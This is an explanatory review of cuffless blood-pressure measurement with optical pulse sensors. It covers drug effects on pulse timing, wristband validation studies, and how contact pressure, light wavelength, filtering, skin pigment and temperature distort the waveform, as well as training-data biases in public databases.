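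*Differential Effects of Angiotensin-II Compared to Phenylephrine on Arterial Stiffness and Hemodynamics* describes an experiment in which 30 volunteers received angiotensin-II and phenylephrine, which both constrict blood vessels, in separate sessions. The researchers adjusted the infusions until systolic pressure matched, starting with a target of 140 to 150 mmHg, but the drugs still affected arterial stiffness differently. Stiffness determines how fast the pulse travels, so a formula that estimates blood pressure from pulse timing may not hold under one drug if it was fitted under the other.

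### When a drug acts on the heart

Pulse arrival time includes the pre-ejection period (PEP), when the main pumping chamber contracts against a closed valve until the pressure inside it exceeds the pressure in the aorta. The PEP's length depends on how hard the muscle contracts, how full the chamber is and how high the aortic pressure is. A drug can change any of these without changing the arteries' properties.

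Beta-blockers slow the heart and weaken its contraction by blocking the effect of adrenaline, so PEP should get longer. If it lengthened by 5 milliseconds and the arteries did not change, a timing model using the slopes that Finnegan and colleagues measured would estimate a systolic pressure 2 to 15 mmHg lower, depending on the person. Beta-blockers do usually lower blood pressure, so the estimate would move in the right direction and the error would be hard to notice. But part of the estimated drop would reflect the change in the heart's contraction rather than a fall in pressure.

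Phenylephrine lengthened PEP by 5.5 milliseconds on average because it raised the pressure that the heart has to overcome. Arrival time therefore fell by only 12.0 milliseconds, although transit time fell by 16.8. Finnegan and colleagues conclude that PEP can be neglected during phenylephrine infusions, because it changed much less than transit time did. Arrival time also correlated with systolic pressure almost as strongly as transit time did (−0.89 against −0.92), so a formula fitted to each person could account for most of the effect of PEP.

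Because of PEP, a formula fitted under one drug can be wrong under another. On the study's averages, each millisecond by which arrival time shortens under phenylephrine corresponds to a rise of about 1.8 mmHg in systolic pressure. Another drug might raise pressure by the same 21 mmHg and shorten transit time by the same 16.8 milliseconds, but also make the heart contract harder, shortening PEP by 5.5 milliseconds. Arrival time would then fall by 22.3 milliseconds, and a formula fitted under phenylephrine would estimate a rise of about 39 mmHg.

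Payne and colleagues gave 12 healthy volunteers four drugs with different effects: nitroglycerin, the constrictors angiotensin and norepinephrine, and salbutamol, an asthma drug that also stimulates the heart. According to Finnegan and colleagues, changes in PEP made up 12–35% of the changes in arrival time. The review by Mukkamala and colleagues reports that arrival time at the finger had a correlation of −0.14 with diastolic pressure, which is close to useless. The correlation was −0.64 when the researchers timed the pulse from the opening of the aortic valve, detected from the chest's electrical impedance.

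Removing PEP slightly weakened the correlation with systolic pressure, from −0.62 to −0.57. PEP and systolic pressure both depend partly on how strongly the heart contracts, so PEP carries some information about systolic pressure. Finnegan and colleagues cite work by Wong and colleagues, who suggested that arrival time can track pressure better than transit time after exercise, when PEP changes in proportion to pressure. But in a study of six anaesthetised dogs given various drugs, the systolic error was 9.8 mmHg with arrival time and 5.3 mmHg with transit time. Whether including PEP improves or worsens the estimate seems to depend on what is changing the pressure, which a watch cannot detect.

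### Blood pressure tablets and anaesthetics

The drugs that most people with hypertension take have been studied much less than nitroglycerin or phenylephrine for their effect on pulse-wave models. Based on physiology, calcium channel blockers such as amlodipine should make the pulse taller and slower, partly independently of the fall in pressure, because they relax the muscle in the artery walls. ACE inhibitors and angiotensin receptor blockers reduce the effect of angiotensin, a hormone that constricts arteries. Diuretics remove fluid, so the heart fills less, which could make the pulse smaller and PEP longer.

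Eight of the 32 people whom Block and colleagues analysed had hypertension, and their tablets included metoprolol (a beta-blocker), lisinopril (an ACE inhibitor), losartan (an angiotensin receptor blocker), amlodipine (a calcium channel blocker) and a diuretic. Eight people on such a mixture are too few to compare the drugs. Lin and colleagues adjusted for classes of blood pressure drug in their study of age and pulse shape, but they compared age groups and did not test a blood pressure model. Neither study reports a model's error for people taking any of these classes of drug. Developers also cannot calculate this error from a hospital database that has no medication records.

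Spinal anaesthesia blocks the nerves that keep vessels in the lower body tight, so the vessels widen and pressure falls. In a study that Mukkamala and colleagues list, the correlation between the pulse's arrival time at the toe and mean pressure was −0.74 in 58 patients with normal pressure and −0.67 in 15 patients with hypertension caused by pregnancy. These correlations are strong for this field. However, the wider vessels and the lower pressure both delay the pulse, and they occur together, so the study cannot separate their effects.

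General anaesthesia is harder to interpret because anaesthetic drugs can widen vessels and weaken the heart's contraction, and the anaesthetist may give a constricting drug minutes later to raise the pressure again. The correlation of only −0.37 in 2,309 surgical patients was measured amid all these effects, as well as blood loss and surgical stimulation. It is consistent with the idea that a mixture of drugs weakens the relation, but it doesn't show how much any one anaesthetic contributes.

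Changes in muscle tone cause problems even for devices that measure pressure. In volume clamping, a small finger cuff constantly adjusts its pressure to hold the artery at a fixed volume, which a PPG sensor monitors. Mukkamala and colleagues note that the right volume shifts as the artery's muscle tightens or relaxes, so the device has to find it again frequently. The artery under a watch changes in the same way, but the watch has no cuff to check it.

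### Changing pressure by several means in the same people

A test with one drug, or with exercise alone, can make a pulse feature seem to track blood pressure better than it does, because everything that affects the feature may change in step with pressure. Block and colleagues therefore used four interventions that work differently. Mental arithmetic acts mainly on the heart, cold water constricts the vessels, and nitroglycerin widens them. Slow breathing, at six breaths a minute, was expected to lower pressure but barely changed it. A physician measured blood pressure with a cuff and stethoscope, while sensors recorded an electrocardiogram and PPG signals at the ear, finger and toe.

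The volunteers' systolic pressure had an average range of 25 mmHg and their diastolic pressure 15 mmHg. The two were only partly correlated (0.49), so the team could test which one each measure followed. The table compares this experiment with others that also measured arrival time at the finger. The figures for Finnegan and colleagues are medians, and the rest come from the review by Mukkamala and colleagues.

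| What changed the pressure | People | Correlation with SBP | Correlation with DBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phenylephrine alone | 27 | −0.89 | −0.84 |
| Mental arithmetic, cold water, stair climbing | 22 | −0.70 | −0.55 |
| Nitroglycerin, angiotensin, norepinephrine, salbutamol | 12 | −0.62 | −0.14 |
| Cold water, handgrip, cycling | 22 | −0.53 | −0.36 |
| Slow breathing, mental arithmetic, cold water, nitroglycerin | 32 | −0.42 | −0.28 |

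The single-drug study has by far the strongest correlations. Part of the difference may come from the methods, since Finnegan and colleagues smoothed their timing signals and interpolated between cuff readings, and the other studies used different reference devices. I would still expect physiology to account for most of the gap.

Block and colleagues found that arrival time at the toe correlated most strongly with systolic pressure (r = −0.63). It explains about 40% of the variation within a person, compared with about 18% for the finger. This is probably because the pulse travels to the toe along the whole aorta, which has less muscle than smaller arteries and so responds less to changes in muscle tone. But a toe sensor would be awkward to wear all day.

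With nitroglycerin, arrival time at the toe lengthened as systolic pressure fell, which supports the method. But Block and colleagues point out that the drug may have lengthened arrival time by relaxing the arteries, regardless of any change in pressure, so the agreement could be a coincidence. Diastolic pressure did not change, though a model using the same timing would have estimated a fall. However, correlations were similar in volunteers who never received the drug, so the overall result does not depend on it.

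Pulse height did not reliably track blood pressure, since it rose with both arithmetic and nitroglycerin although pressure moved in opposite directions. A few shape features did slightly better. In a study that Mukkamala and colleagues describe, two measures of upstroke duration added information about within-person changes in systolic pressure to a model that also used pulse arrival time. One, measured at the finger, was the time from the foot of the pulse to the minimum of its second derivative. The other, measured at the ear, was the height of the pulse divided by its steepest slope.

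Both upstroke times got longer as pressure rose, whereas a stronger heartbeat should raise pressure and shorten the upstroke. Small arteries smooth the pulse, and higher pressure may lengthen the upstroke by increasing this smoothing. This explanation is plausible but not established. If the direction of the link between upstroke time and pressure depends on which mechanism dominates, a model that relies on upstroke time could easily be wrong in a new situation.

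Block and colleagues scored the results by correlation because the spread of errors in mmHg can look small when pressure hardly changes, even for a method that always predicts the person's average. The error spread also doesn't show direction, so a feature that moved the wrong way in one person could still appear to fit well.

### Does a cuffless device notice that treatment is working?

Frequent readings would help most in the weeks after a person starts or increases a blood pressure drug, because the doctor needs to know whether the dose is enough. The device's calibration is also most likely to go wrong in those weeks. A timing model relies on lower pressure slowing the pulse wave, but if the drug also relaxes the arteries or weakens the heartbeat, the constants from the earlier cuff reading no longer fit. A device can also fail by staying close to the calibration value even when blood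 pressure changes.

Tan, Gnanenthiran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the ability of a commercially available cuffless wearable device*, tested the Aktiia wristband, which analyses the shape of the pulse. Patients wore it for a week on their existing treatment and two weeks on a stronger one, and took cuff readings at home each morning and evening. The team calibrated the wristband only at the start. Average systolic pressure fell by 19.7 mmHg and diastolic by 11.5 mmHg when measured by the cuff. The wristband showed falls of only 1.0 and 0.8 mmHg, so a doctor relying on it would have seen almost no effect from the stronger treatment.

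These figures come from only three of the eight patients recruited, because two dropped out and the wristband recorded no readings for another three. The pattern was the same in all three patients with readings, and it matches a separate part of the study, in which the wristband missed most of the normal fall in pressure during sleep. This consistency makes a chance result less likely, but three patients are too few to show how often the failure occurs.

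*Continual Versus Occasional Blood Pressure (COOL-BP) in Remote Hypertension Management* (Unlu, Cannon and colleagues, 2025) tested the same device and reached a more favourable conclusion. Five patients had enough readings around a total of eight medication changes. The wristband matched the home cuff on the direction of the systolic change in seven of the eight (87.5%). The team counted any change of 4 mmHg or less as no change, and excluded periods in which the device was recalibrated. Three of the paper's authors worked for Aktiia.

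The 87.5% agreement is less reassuring than it sounds. In four of the eight cases, neither device showed a change, so a wristband that always reported its calibration value would also have matched the cuff in those four. The cuff showed a fall in the other four, and the wristband showed one in three of them. The figure also measures only agreement on direction, so a fall of 20 mmHg on the cuff and 5 mmHg on the wristband would count as a match. The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest, and with three and five patients, neither could compare one class of drug with another.

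A different device did better in a slightly larger group. In *Tracking Blood Pressure Changes in Hypertension Management with a Cuffless Wearable Device* (2025), Proença, Bonnier and colleagues followed 15 patients on blood pressure treatment over four clinic visits in six weeks. They used an optical upper-arm monitor from CSEM, a Swiss research centre. When systolic pressure changed by more than 15 mmHg between visits, the monitor and the cuff showed the same direction of change 95.5% of the time. Across all changes, the difference between the two averaged −2.6 mmHg, with a standard deviation of 11.4 mmHg.

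Large changes in blood pressure are the easiest to measure correctly, but many treatment adjustments produce smaller ones. If a patient's systolic pressure fell by 10 mmHg, and the monitor's errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 11.4 mmHg and no bias, it would show no fall, or a rise, about one time in five. Some of that scatter comes from errors in the cuff used for comparison, so the monitor may be somewhat more accurate than this. Averaging many readings over a week would reduce the random part of the error, but not an error caused by the drug itself, which has the same sign in every reading for as long as the patient takes the drug.

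## How do contact pressure, skin and sensor hardware change the waveform?

A tighter strap can have the same effect as a nitrate tablet. Both make the artery under the sensor easier to stretch, so the recorded pulse can grow when blood pressure has not risen. With a strap, the cause is a fall in transmural pressure. If $P_a$ is the mean arterial pressure and $P_c$ is the contact pressure, with which the sensor presses on the skin, the mean transmural pressure is

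$$P_t = P_a - P_c$$

External pressure takes some of the load off the stiff collagen in the artery wall, so the wall slackens and the artery's volume changes more with each heartbeat. The change is largest when the contact pressure equals the mean pressure inside the artery, which makes $P_t$ zero. As contact pressure rises further, the artery closes for more of each beat, and the pulse shrinks until it disappears at a contact pressure above systolic pressure. Automatic arm cuffs use the same rise and fall in pulse size to find the mean pressure.

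The table shows three contact pressures for a person with a blood pressure of 120/75 mmHg, which gives a mean of 90. For illustration, it assumes that the artery's compliance grows by half each time the transmural pressure falls by 30 mmHg.

| Contact pressure (mmHg) | Transmural pressure at diastole / mean / systole (mmHg) | Pulse height (first row = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 45 / 60 / 90 | 1 |
| 60 | 15 / 30 / 60 | 1.5 |
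| 90 | −15 / 0 / 30 | up to 2.25 |

The pulse more than doubles in height although blood pressure stays at 120/75. In the last row, the artery is partly closed at the start of every beat, which also distorts the foot of the pulse.

A change in blood pressure can also alter the waveform when the strap's contact pressure stays constant. If contact pressure is 60 mmHg and mean arterial pressure falls overnight from 90 to 70 mmHg, transmural pressure falls from 30 to 10 mmHg. Under the same rule, compliance rises by about 31%. If the gap between systolic and diastolic pressure does not change, the pulse grows by the same proportion while blood pressure falls, as can happen after a nitrate tablet.

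### Experiments with increasing pressure

In *Investigating the impact of contact pressure on photoplethysmograms*, Sirkiä, Panula and Kaisti (2024) tested the theory on 19 healthy people aged 21 to 68. They built a small inflatable cuff that pressed a sensor with green, red and infrared light against the fingertip. The pressure rose by 10 mmHg every ten seconds, usually to 150 mmHg, and each person went through the sequence twice.

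With red and infrared light, the pulse was tallest when the cuff pressure matched the mean arterial pressure, as the theory predicts. With green light, it was tallest at a pressure 30 to 40 mmHg lower, or roughly 55 to 60 mmHg for the group's average mean arterial pressure of 93 mmHg. Green light reaches only shallow vessels, where the pressure is lower, so less contact pressure is needed to unload them. The same strap tension can therefore be too tight for green light and too loose for red or infrared.

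Blood pressure is hard to hold fixed in people, so May, Mejía-Mejía and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Contact Pressure in Reflectance Photoplethysmography*, used an artificial vessel 3 mm deep in soft silicone. A pump pushed dark fluid through it 60 times a minute at four pressures, from 93/50 to 171/132 mmHg. A motor slowly lowered a red and infrared sensor onto the silicone until the vessel closed. The signal-to-noise ratio was highest at contact pressures between 35.1 and 48.1 mmHg.

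This supports the rise and fall but not the rest of the theory. The best contact pressure should have increased as the mean pressure in the vessel rose from 64 to 145 mmHg across the four states, but with infrared light it stayed between 39 and 44 mmHg. The range of 35 to 48 mmHg is not a reliable target for a watch, because silicone may transmit pressure differently from flesh and the silicone vessel's wall does not stiffen like a living artery.

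One small experiment did not find the fall. In *Influence of external contact pressure in reflection mode photoplethysmography*, Bangari, Knop and colleagues (2026) used a screw and spring to press a red-light sensor on the fingertips of three healthy adults. As the pressure rose from 20 to 180 mmHg, the main peak kept growing and reached 2.5 times its initial height. The notch reached 5 times its initial height, and the second peak doubled. The team calculated the pressure from the spring's compression and the sensor's area. But 180 mmHg should close the arteries of a healthy adult at rest, so the pressure that reached the arteries was probably much lower.

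The pressure a sensor puts on the skin depends on the contact area as well as the force. Half a newton over 1 cm² is about 38 mmHg, but over half that area it is 75 mmHg. Yang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Contact Conditions in Wearable Reflectance Photoplethysmography*, reviewed 21 studies of contact force or pressure and found only one that reported the contact area, so recommended values are hard to compare. *Machine-Learning Classification of Pulse Waveform Quality* cites a range of 4 to 40 kPa in which the pulse keeps its shape. The top of that range is 300 mmHg, which would close almost anyone's arteries if it reached them.

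The next table shows how widely the reported optimum varies. Most of the values come from a comparison by May and colleagues, who had to guess the contact area for some of them.

| Site | What the researchers wanted to measure | Best contact pressure (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|
| Adult finger | Ratio of AC to DC | 21–105 |
| Child's finger, under anaesthesia | Changes with breathing | 6–9 |
| Forearm and wrist, during exercise | Heart rate | 30–37 |
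| Wrist, stepping exercise | Heart rate | 54 |
| Wrist, treadmill | Heart rate | about 60 |
| Forehead | Blood oxygen despite movement | 90 |
| Three leg arteries | Arterial stiffness | 81–114 |

Despite these differences, Yang and colleagues found a common pattern in the shape of the pulse. Ho and colleagues showed it most clearly. They recorded 27 healthy young people in six sessions, clamping the wrist sensor a little tighter each time and using a fingertip sensor as a reference. At low force, the wrist pulse often had a single peak or disappeared in noise. At moderate force, it had a main peak, a notch and a second peak. At high force, it could become a single, distorted peak again.

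By hiding the notch, a loose strap or a very tight one can make a 25-year-old's pulse resemble a 75-year-old's.

The signal can also change while contact pressure stays constant. In a thesis at the University of Turku, Sirkiä found that the three colours responded differently when the sensor held a fairly high pressure for some time, possibly because some small vessels widen in response to the pressure. Blood pressure in the wrist falls by about 0.8 mmHg for each centimetre the arm rises above the heart, so raising the wrist by 20 cm lowers transmural pressure by about 15 mmHg with no change to the strap. In a dataset of 1,142 people that Yang and colleagues discuss, wrist signal quality depended strongly on posture and on the sensor's height relative to the heart.

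### Pulse height changes most, timing least

Sirkiä and colleagues used the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, to measure how much each feature varied as the contact pressure rose from almost nothing to the mean arterial pressure.

| Feature | Green | Red | Infrared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height and perfusion index | 16% | 21% | 25% |
| Times within the pulse, upstroke slope | 4% | 6% | 6% |
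| Ratios, such as the reflection index and $b/a$ | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| Arrival time of the foot after the heart's electrical signal | 3.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

The artificial vessel gave a similar ranking. May and colleagues correlated 17 features of each pulse with contact force. Beat duration, pulse width and rise time had the weakest correlations, while height and area had the strongest. This method can miss some effects of force, because a feature that rises and then falls by the same amount can have a correlation near zero, but agreement with the finger study makes the ranking more credible.

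A small percentage change in the waveform can still cause a large error in a blood pressure model. In the Turku experiment, the ratio $b/a$, which reflects arterial stiffness, ranged only from −0.76 to −0.68 with infrared light. When Sirkiä and colleagues converted these values to age with a published formula, changes in contact pressure alone moved the estimate between 33 and 43 years. The shift of 0.08 in $b/a$ is close to the gap of 0.105 that Diana and colleagues found between people with diabetes and people with hypertension alone.

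The ratio can vary much more at other sites. Grabovskis and colleagues, in *Effect of probe contact pressure on the photoplethysmographic assessment* (2013), pressed an infrared sensor over large arteries in five healthy people at 0 to 15 kPa (up to about 113 mmHg). The ratio varied by more than 300% across these pressures, but by less than 5% when they repeated the measurement at the best pressure for each site. This was a pilot study, but it suggests that ratios are stable only over a limited range of pressures.

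Arrival time varies least in percentage terms, but blood pressure estimates depend on differences of a few milliseconds. Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2020) measured arrival time at the finger in healthy volunteers while varying the contact pressure. Yang and colleagues report that the arrival of the pulse's foot shifted by 22 milliseconds and that of its peak by 40. The team estimated the resulting blood pressure errors at about 11 and 20 mmHg, or 0.5 mmHg per millisecond. That rate is close to the lowest that Finnegan and colleagues found among their volunteers on phenylephrine, so the same shift would cause a larger error for many people.

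In theory, contact pressure can delay the pulse in two ways. Pressing on an artery slackens it, so the pulse should travel more slowly and arrive later. At higher contact pressure, the artery also stays shut until the pressure of the incoming beat exceeds the pressure outside, which delays the foot of the waveform. In a model by Teng and Zhang, transit time lengthens with contact force until transmural pressure reaches zero, and then levels off.

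Chandrasekhar and colleagues found that arrival time first fell and then rose as the contact pressure passed diastolic pressure. Sirkiä and colleagues, using red and infrared light, saw only the rise. Their sensor took 100 samples a second, compared with 1,000 in the earlier study, which may have hidden the fall. Because even the direction of the change depends on the contact pressure, a fixed correction would not work. Both teams' results support timing the foot rather than the peak, at least with red and infrared light, where the foot moved by 9 to 10 milliseconds and the peak by 20 to 26.

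Heart rate escapes most of this. Suppose that contact pressure delays every pulse by $\delta$. The interval between two pulses that start at $t_1$ and $t_2$ is then

$$(t_2 + \delta) - (t_1 + \delta) = t_2 - t_1$$

If the strap delays every pulse by the same $\delta$, the delay cancels out of the intervals between beats. It does not cancel out of arrival time, which is measured from the heart's electrical signal, because the strap does not affect that signal. If $\delta$ changes from beat to beat, as it may when the wrist bends, the heart rate averaged over many beats stays almost correct, but heart rate variability, the small differences between successive intervals, becomes inaccurate.

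Contact pressure affects heart rate readings mainly through movement and noise. *Experimental Analysis on the Effect of Contact Pressure and Activity Level* (Scardulla et al., 2025) compared readings from a wrist sensor at 20, 60 and 75 mmHg with those from a chest strap while 25 healthy volunteers walked and ran on a treadmill at 3, 6 and 8 km/h. Overall accuracy and precision were best at 60 mmHg, although the best pressure varied between people. A loose sensor slides on the skin, while a very tight one squeezes out the blood it should measure. In an earlier test by the same team with 17 people, contact pressure affected the quality of the readings more than exercise intensity did.

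Sirkiä and colleagues recommend measuring pulse features at a contact pressure above 20–30 mmHg but below diastolic pressure, and advise against using pulse height. A watchmaker can follow that advice for the average wearer, but the upper limit varies with diastolic pressure, which the watch is supposed to estimate.

### Light, site and sampling

Joshi and colleagues note that light sent through the finger gives a more faithful waveform than light reflected from the wrist, and the wrist signal is more affected by movement and changes in blood flow. Contact pressure also works differently, because a clip squeezes the finger from both sides, whereas a watch presses on one side of an uneven wrist. For that reason, Yang and colleagues warn against applying pressure ranges from reflected-light sensors to clips and rings.

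Sensors that measure reflected light can record the pulse upside down. According to *Exploration of the Conditions for Occurrence of Photoplethysmographic Signal Inversion*, this depends on the sensor's position relative to the artery, the colour of the light and the contact pressure. Inversion does not affect the measured average heart rate, because an upside-down pulse repeats as often as an upright one. But software that locates the foot, the notch or the steepest rise may mark the wrong points.

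The colour of the light affects the pulse's timing as well as the best contact pressure. In the Turku study, the foot of the pulse arrived up to 31 milliseconds later with green light than with infrared, and the peak up to 58 milliseconds later, because the pulse takes time to travel from deep arteries to shallow vessels. At 0.5 mmHg per millisecond, those delays correspond to blood pressure differences of about 15 and 29 mmHg. A timing formula fitted with infrared light therefore needs new constants for a green sensor.

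The relationship between pulse shape and blood pressure can also vary with the colour of the light. In *Multi-Wavelength PPG Amplitude Ratio Features for Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation*, Chang, Lee and colleagues (2026) recorded red, infrared and green light at one fingertip in 48 volunteers with a mean age of 63, and took one cuff reading after each 90-second recording. The ratio of the main peak's height to the notch's height correlated with systolic pressure at 0.39 in red light, 0.41 in infrared and 0.56 in green. Upstroke time showed the opposite order, with its correlation falling from 0.43 in red to 0.30 in green. A model trained on infrared pulses would therefore give both features the wrong weight in green pulses, even from the same finger at the same moment.

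Chang and colleagues also tested how well each kind of feature predicted systolic pressure in people left out of the fitting. The root-mean-square error was 17 to 18 mmHg with timing features, 14 to 16 with height ratios and 33 to 37 with plain heights. Systolic pressure in the group had a standard deviation of 19.2 mmHg, so plain heights did much worse than predicting the average for everyone. This would be expected if height depends on skin, contact and temperature as much as on pressure. Combining selected features from all three colours reduced the error to 12.9 mmHg. The team reports that this model explained 87% of the variance, but an error of 12.9 mmHg corresponds to about 55%.

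These differences matter because, as Chang and colleagues point out, the major public databases contain mainly red and infrared signals at fewer than 250 samples a second, while watches often use green light. At 125 samples a second, samples are 8 milliseconds apart, so taking the nearest one can misplace a landmark by up to 4 milliseconds. At the rates that Finnegan and colleagues found, a 4-millisecond error alone would shift a blood pressure estimate from a single arrival time by 2 to 12 mmHg. Interpolating between samples and averaging over many beats removes much of this error. The same timing imprecision changes a heart rate measured over ten beats by only about 0.1%.

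### How a filter moves the notch

The low-pass filter that removes high-frequency noise also removes some of the pulse. A pulse that repeats once a second has components at 1, 2, 3 Hz and so on, and narrow details such as the notch consist largely of the higher frequencies.

An invented pulse shows the effect. Let it consist of a tall hump at 0.20 seconds and a lower one at 0.45 seconds:

$$f(t) = e^{-\frac{(t-0.20)^2}{2(0.06)^2}} + 0.4\,e^{-\frac{(t-0.45)^2}{2(0.08)^2}}$$

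The filter replaces each point with a weighted average of its neighbours on both sides, using bell-shaped weights with a standard deviation of 45 milliseconds. It keeps 96% of a 1 Hz component, 70% at 3 Hz and 37% at 5 Hz.

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Time of main peak | 200 ms | 202 ms |
| Time of notch | 339 ms | 361 ms |
| Height of notch (% of main peak) | 22% | 37% |
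| Height of second peak (% of main peak) | 40% | 44% |
| Main peak divided by notch | 4.5 | 2.7 |

The notch moves 22 milliseconds later, although the main peak hardly moves. Averaging spreads both humps into the dip between them, and the tall left hump adds more to the dip than the low right one, so the lowest point rises and shifts right. A somewhat heavier filter, which keeps only 37% at 3 Hz, removes the notch entirely and makes the young pulse look like an old one.

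In this example, the ratio of the main peak to the notch falls by 40% with no change in the person. This ratio was the most useful feature in the study by Chang and colleagues, whose filter passed frequencies up to 5 Hz. Sirkiä and colleagues used a limit of 10 Hz, and May and colleagues used 12 Hz. A threshold for such a ratio therefore applies only to signals that went through the same filter.

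The filter in the example uses samples from before and after each point, so it adds no general delay. A watch that processes the signal live can use only past samples, and many of its filters delay slow and fast components by different amounts. Liao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Filtering-induced changes of pulse transmit time across different ages*, measured this effect on real pulses. They recorded the finger pulse and the electrocardiogram of 100 healthy people, 20 in each of five age groups, at 2,500 samples a second. They then applied a filter that passes frequencies below 3 Hz and blocks those above 5 Hz, and compared eight landmarks, not including the notch, before and after filtering.

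The main peak moved least, by 16 milliseconds on average, which is 8 mmHg at 0.5 mmHg per millisecond. An earlier study by the same group found average shifts of more than 100 milliseconds. Calibration could absorb a constant shift, but the shift depended on age. For the steepest point of the upstroke, age accounted for 47% of the variation in the shift between people. The filter therefore adds an age-dependent error to a signal that already changes with age, and a single correction for everyone would not remove it.

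Liao and colleagues note that many makers of commercial wearables do not disclose their filter settings. Researchers who receive a filtered signal from such a device cannot tell whether a faint notch comes from the wearer's arteries or from the software.

### Skin pigment, cold and poor blood flow

Melanin, the main pigment of the skin, lies in the outer layer, above the blood vessels. Light crosses it on the way in and again on the way out. A simple model treats it as a grey filter:

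$$I(t) = M \cdot B(t)$$

Here $B(t)$ is the light that would reach the detector without pigment, $M$ is the fraction the pigment lets through, and $I(t)$ is the light that arrives. Because $M$ does not change during a heartbeat, it reduces the steady (DC) and pulsing (AC) parts of the signal by the same factor. If $M$ falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the pulse is half as high, but its shape and the AC/DC ratio stay the same.

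The electronic noise does not shrink with the light, so in this example the pulse is only half as large relative to the noise. Small details such as the notch disappear first, and a quality check may reject more pulses from people with dark skin, who then get fewer readings. Melanin absorbs more green light than infrared, so the loss is greatest for green, the colour that watches use most. A brighter light can make up for the loss but uses more battery. Devices that compare two colours have a further problem because pigment weakens the two unequally, and Joshi and colleagues note that pulse oximeters show a measurable bias in people with darker skin.

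Evidence on blood pressure models is limited. None of the studies in the review by Yang and colleagues adequately examined whether pigment changes the effect of contact pressure on the pulse. One had a single participant, a man with pale skin. The grey-filter model is a reason to expect pigment to lower signal quality rather than change the waveform's shape, but researchers would have to test this with sensors pressed equally hard on skin of different tones.

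Cold shrinks the pulse, as it does in the cold pressor test. *Evaluating Vascular Depth-Dependent Changes in Multi-Wavelength PPG Signals Due to Contact Force* cites an experiment by Teng and Zhang in which most people's pulse was tallest at a contact force of 0.2 to 0.4 newtons, and finger temperature also influenced the readings. Many laboratories avoid the temperature problem by controlling the room. Liao and colleagues kept theirs at 23 °C, but a watch may be worn outdoors in winter.

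Cold and contact pressure probably worsen each other's effects. Cold tightens the arteries that feed the skin, which lowers the pressure in the vessels beyond them. Transmural pressure in those vessels is then lower under the same strap, so a fit that worked indoors may squeeze them shut outdoors. People with shock or diseased limb arteries may have the same problem in a warm room. Yang and colleagues found little direct evidence on contact pressure in older adults or in people with vascular disease, swollen tissue or poor blood flow, because most of the studies recruited healthy volunteers.

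### Attempts at repair

The most direct fix is to hold the contact force constant. Sim and colleagues, as described by Yang and colleagues, built a wrist device with a force sensor and a small heat-driven air actuator that kept the sensor pressed at 0.6 newtons as the wearer changed posture. They tested posture changes on one healthy person and the effect of force on four. Even at constant force, transmural pressure changes with blood pressure, so Panula, Sirkiä and Kaisti propose controlling transmural pressure itself. Their fingertip instrument starts with an arm-cuff reading and a ramp of rising pressure, then adjusts its pressure using the steady part of the PPG signal as feedback. This requires a pump and a cuff, which removes much of the appeal of a cuffless device.

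A cheaper option is to measure the contact force and give it to the model. He and colleagues did this for blood oxygen at the wrist, and adding force features reduced the average error to 0.88 percentage points. Fortin and colleagues tried to avoid the need for a force sensor by training a model to estimate forces between 0 and 2.6 newtons from 55 features of the raw signal. Their only participant was the man with pale skin, who ran the test on himself, so the result shows that the idea can work but not that it works for other people.

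Pham, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable wrist PPG monitoring by mitigating poor skin sensor contact*, correct the signal after recording, without changing the hardware. They trained a neural network to turn a poor wrist pulse into the pulse that a well-pressed fingertip sensor records at the same time. The data came from 22 of the volunteers (mean age 24) in the clamp experiment by Ho and colleagues, split into 13 for training, 4 for tuning and 5 for testing.

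A second network was trained to distinguish the generated pulses from real finger pulses, which pushed the first network towards realistic output. The training also penalised pulses with the wrong number of peaks, and then errors in the heights of the main peak, notch and second peak. The researchers had discarded every stretch of recording in which the finger pulse lacked those three landmarks.

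On the five test volunteers, the average distance between the wrist and finger pulses fell from 0.15 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error in the height of the notch fell from 26% to 10%, and 96% of the pulses without a second peak gained one. The error in heart rate fell from 1.84 to 1.12 beats a minute. The error in one measure of heart rate variability fell much more, from 52 to 9 milliseconds. This is consistent with the argument about cancelling delays, since variability depends on small shifts that average out in the heart rate.

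The team also tested the network on four public datasets, using only recordings of people at rest. Heart-rate estimates improved by 0.04 to 0.31 beats a minute on the three sets that had reference heart rates. The only blood-pressure test set contained seven young, healthy people. Mean absolute error fell from 7.00 to 6.65 mmHg for systolic pressure and from 4.63 to 4.46 mmHg for diastolic pressure. The model using the repaired signal also received five extra features that depend on the notch and second peak, so these blood-pressure improvements include their contribution.

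Five people then wore a prototype watch for 30 minutes a day on five days while they worked at a desk, read or watched videos. The network reduced the heart rate error in all five, in one case from 1.47 to 0.52 beats a minute, bringing it close to that of the finger sensor. The test did not include blood pressure measurements.

The network repairs the notch using only the wrist signal, so when that signal has no notch, it adds one like those of the young volunteers in its training data. This helps if the strap hid a real notch. But in a 70-year-old whose notch has merged with the main peak, the network may add a feature that the arteries did not produce, and a blood pressure model would then treat it as a measurement. Only 19.6% of the pulses in the four public datasets had the ideal shape. Pham and colleagues present this as a sign of how hard good contact is to achieve, but some of the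 remaining 80% may simply be what those people's pulses look like at that site. They say the trained network may not suit older people or people with cardiovascular disease, and suggest retraining it on data from these groups. However, even a perfectly pressed fingertip sensor may record no notch in these people for the network to learn from.

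## Who is in the public databases, and why do scores on them look so good?

The network that repaired wrist signals was trained only on data from young volunteers. Blood pressure models usually have the opposite problem, because most of their training data come from hospital patients with a mean age of about 60.

*Towards trustworthy AI-driven cuffless blood pressure monitoring* (Cisnal, Podder and colleagues, 2026) reviews 86 studies. Of these, 31 used the MIMIC databases and another eight used a smaller set derived from MIMIC. Nearly half of the studies therefore depend on patients from a single hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

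Researchers call the smaller set UCI, after the University of California, Irvine, which hosts it. VitalDB contains recordings of surgical patients at Seoul National University Hospital. *PulseDB* (Wang, Mohseni and colleagues, 2023) combines cleaned ten-second segments from MIMIC-III and VitalDB into one larger set. Three other sources, PPG-BP, BCG and Aurora-BP, contain recordings made outside intensive care and surgery. BCG is named after ballistocardiography and used sensors in a bed to record the small movements that each heartbeat causes in the body. In Aurora-BP, people wore a wrist device in the laboratory and during 24 hours of daily life.

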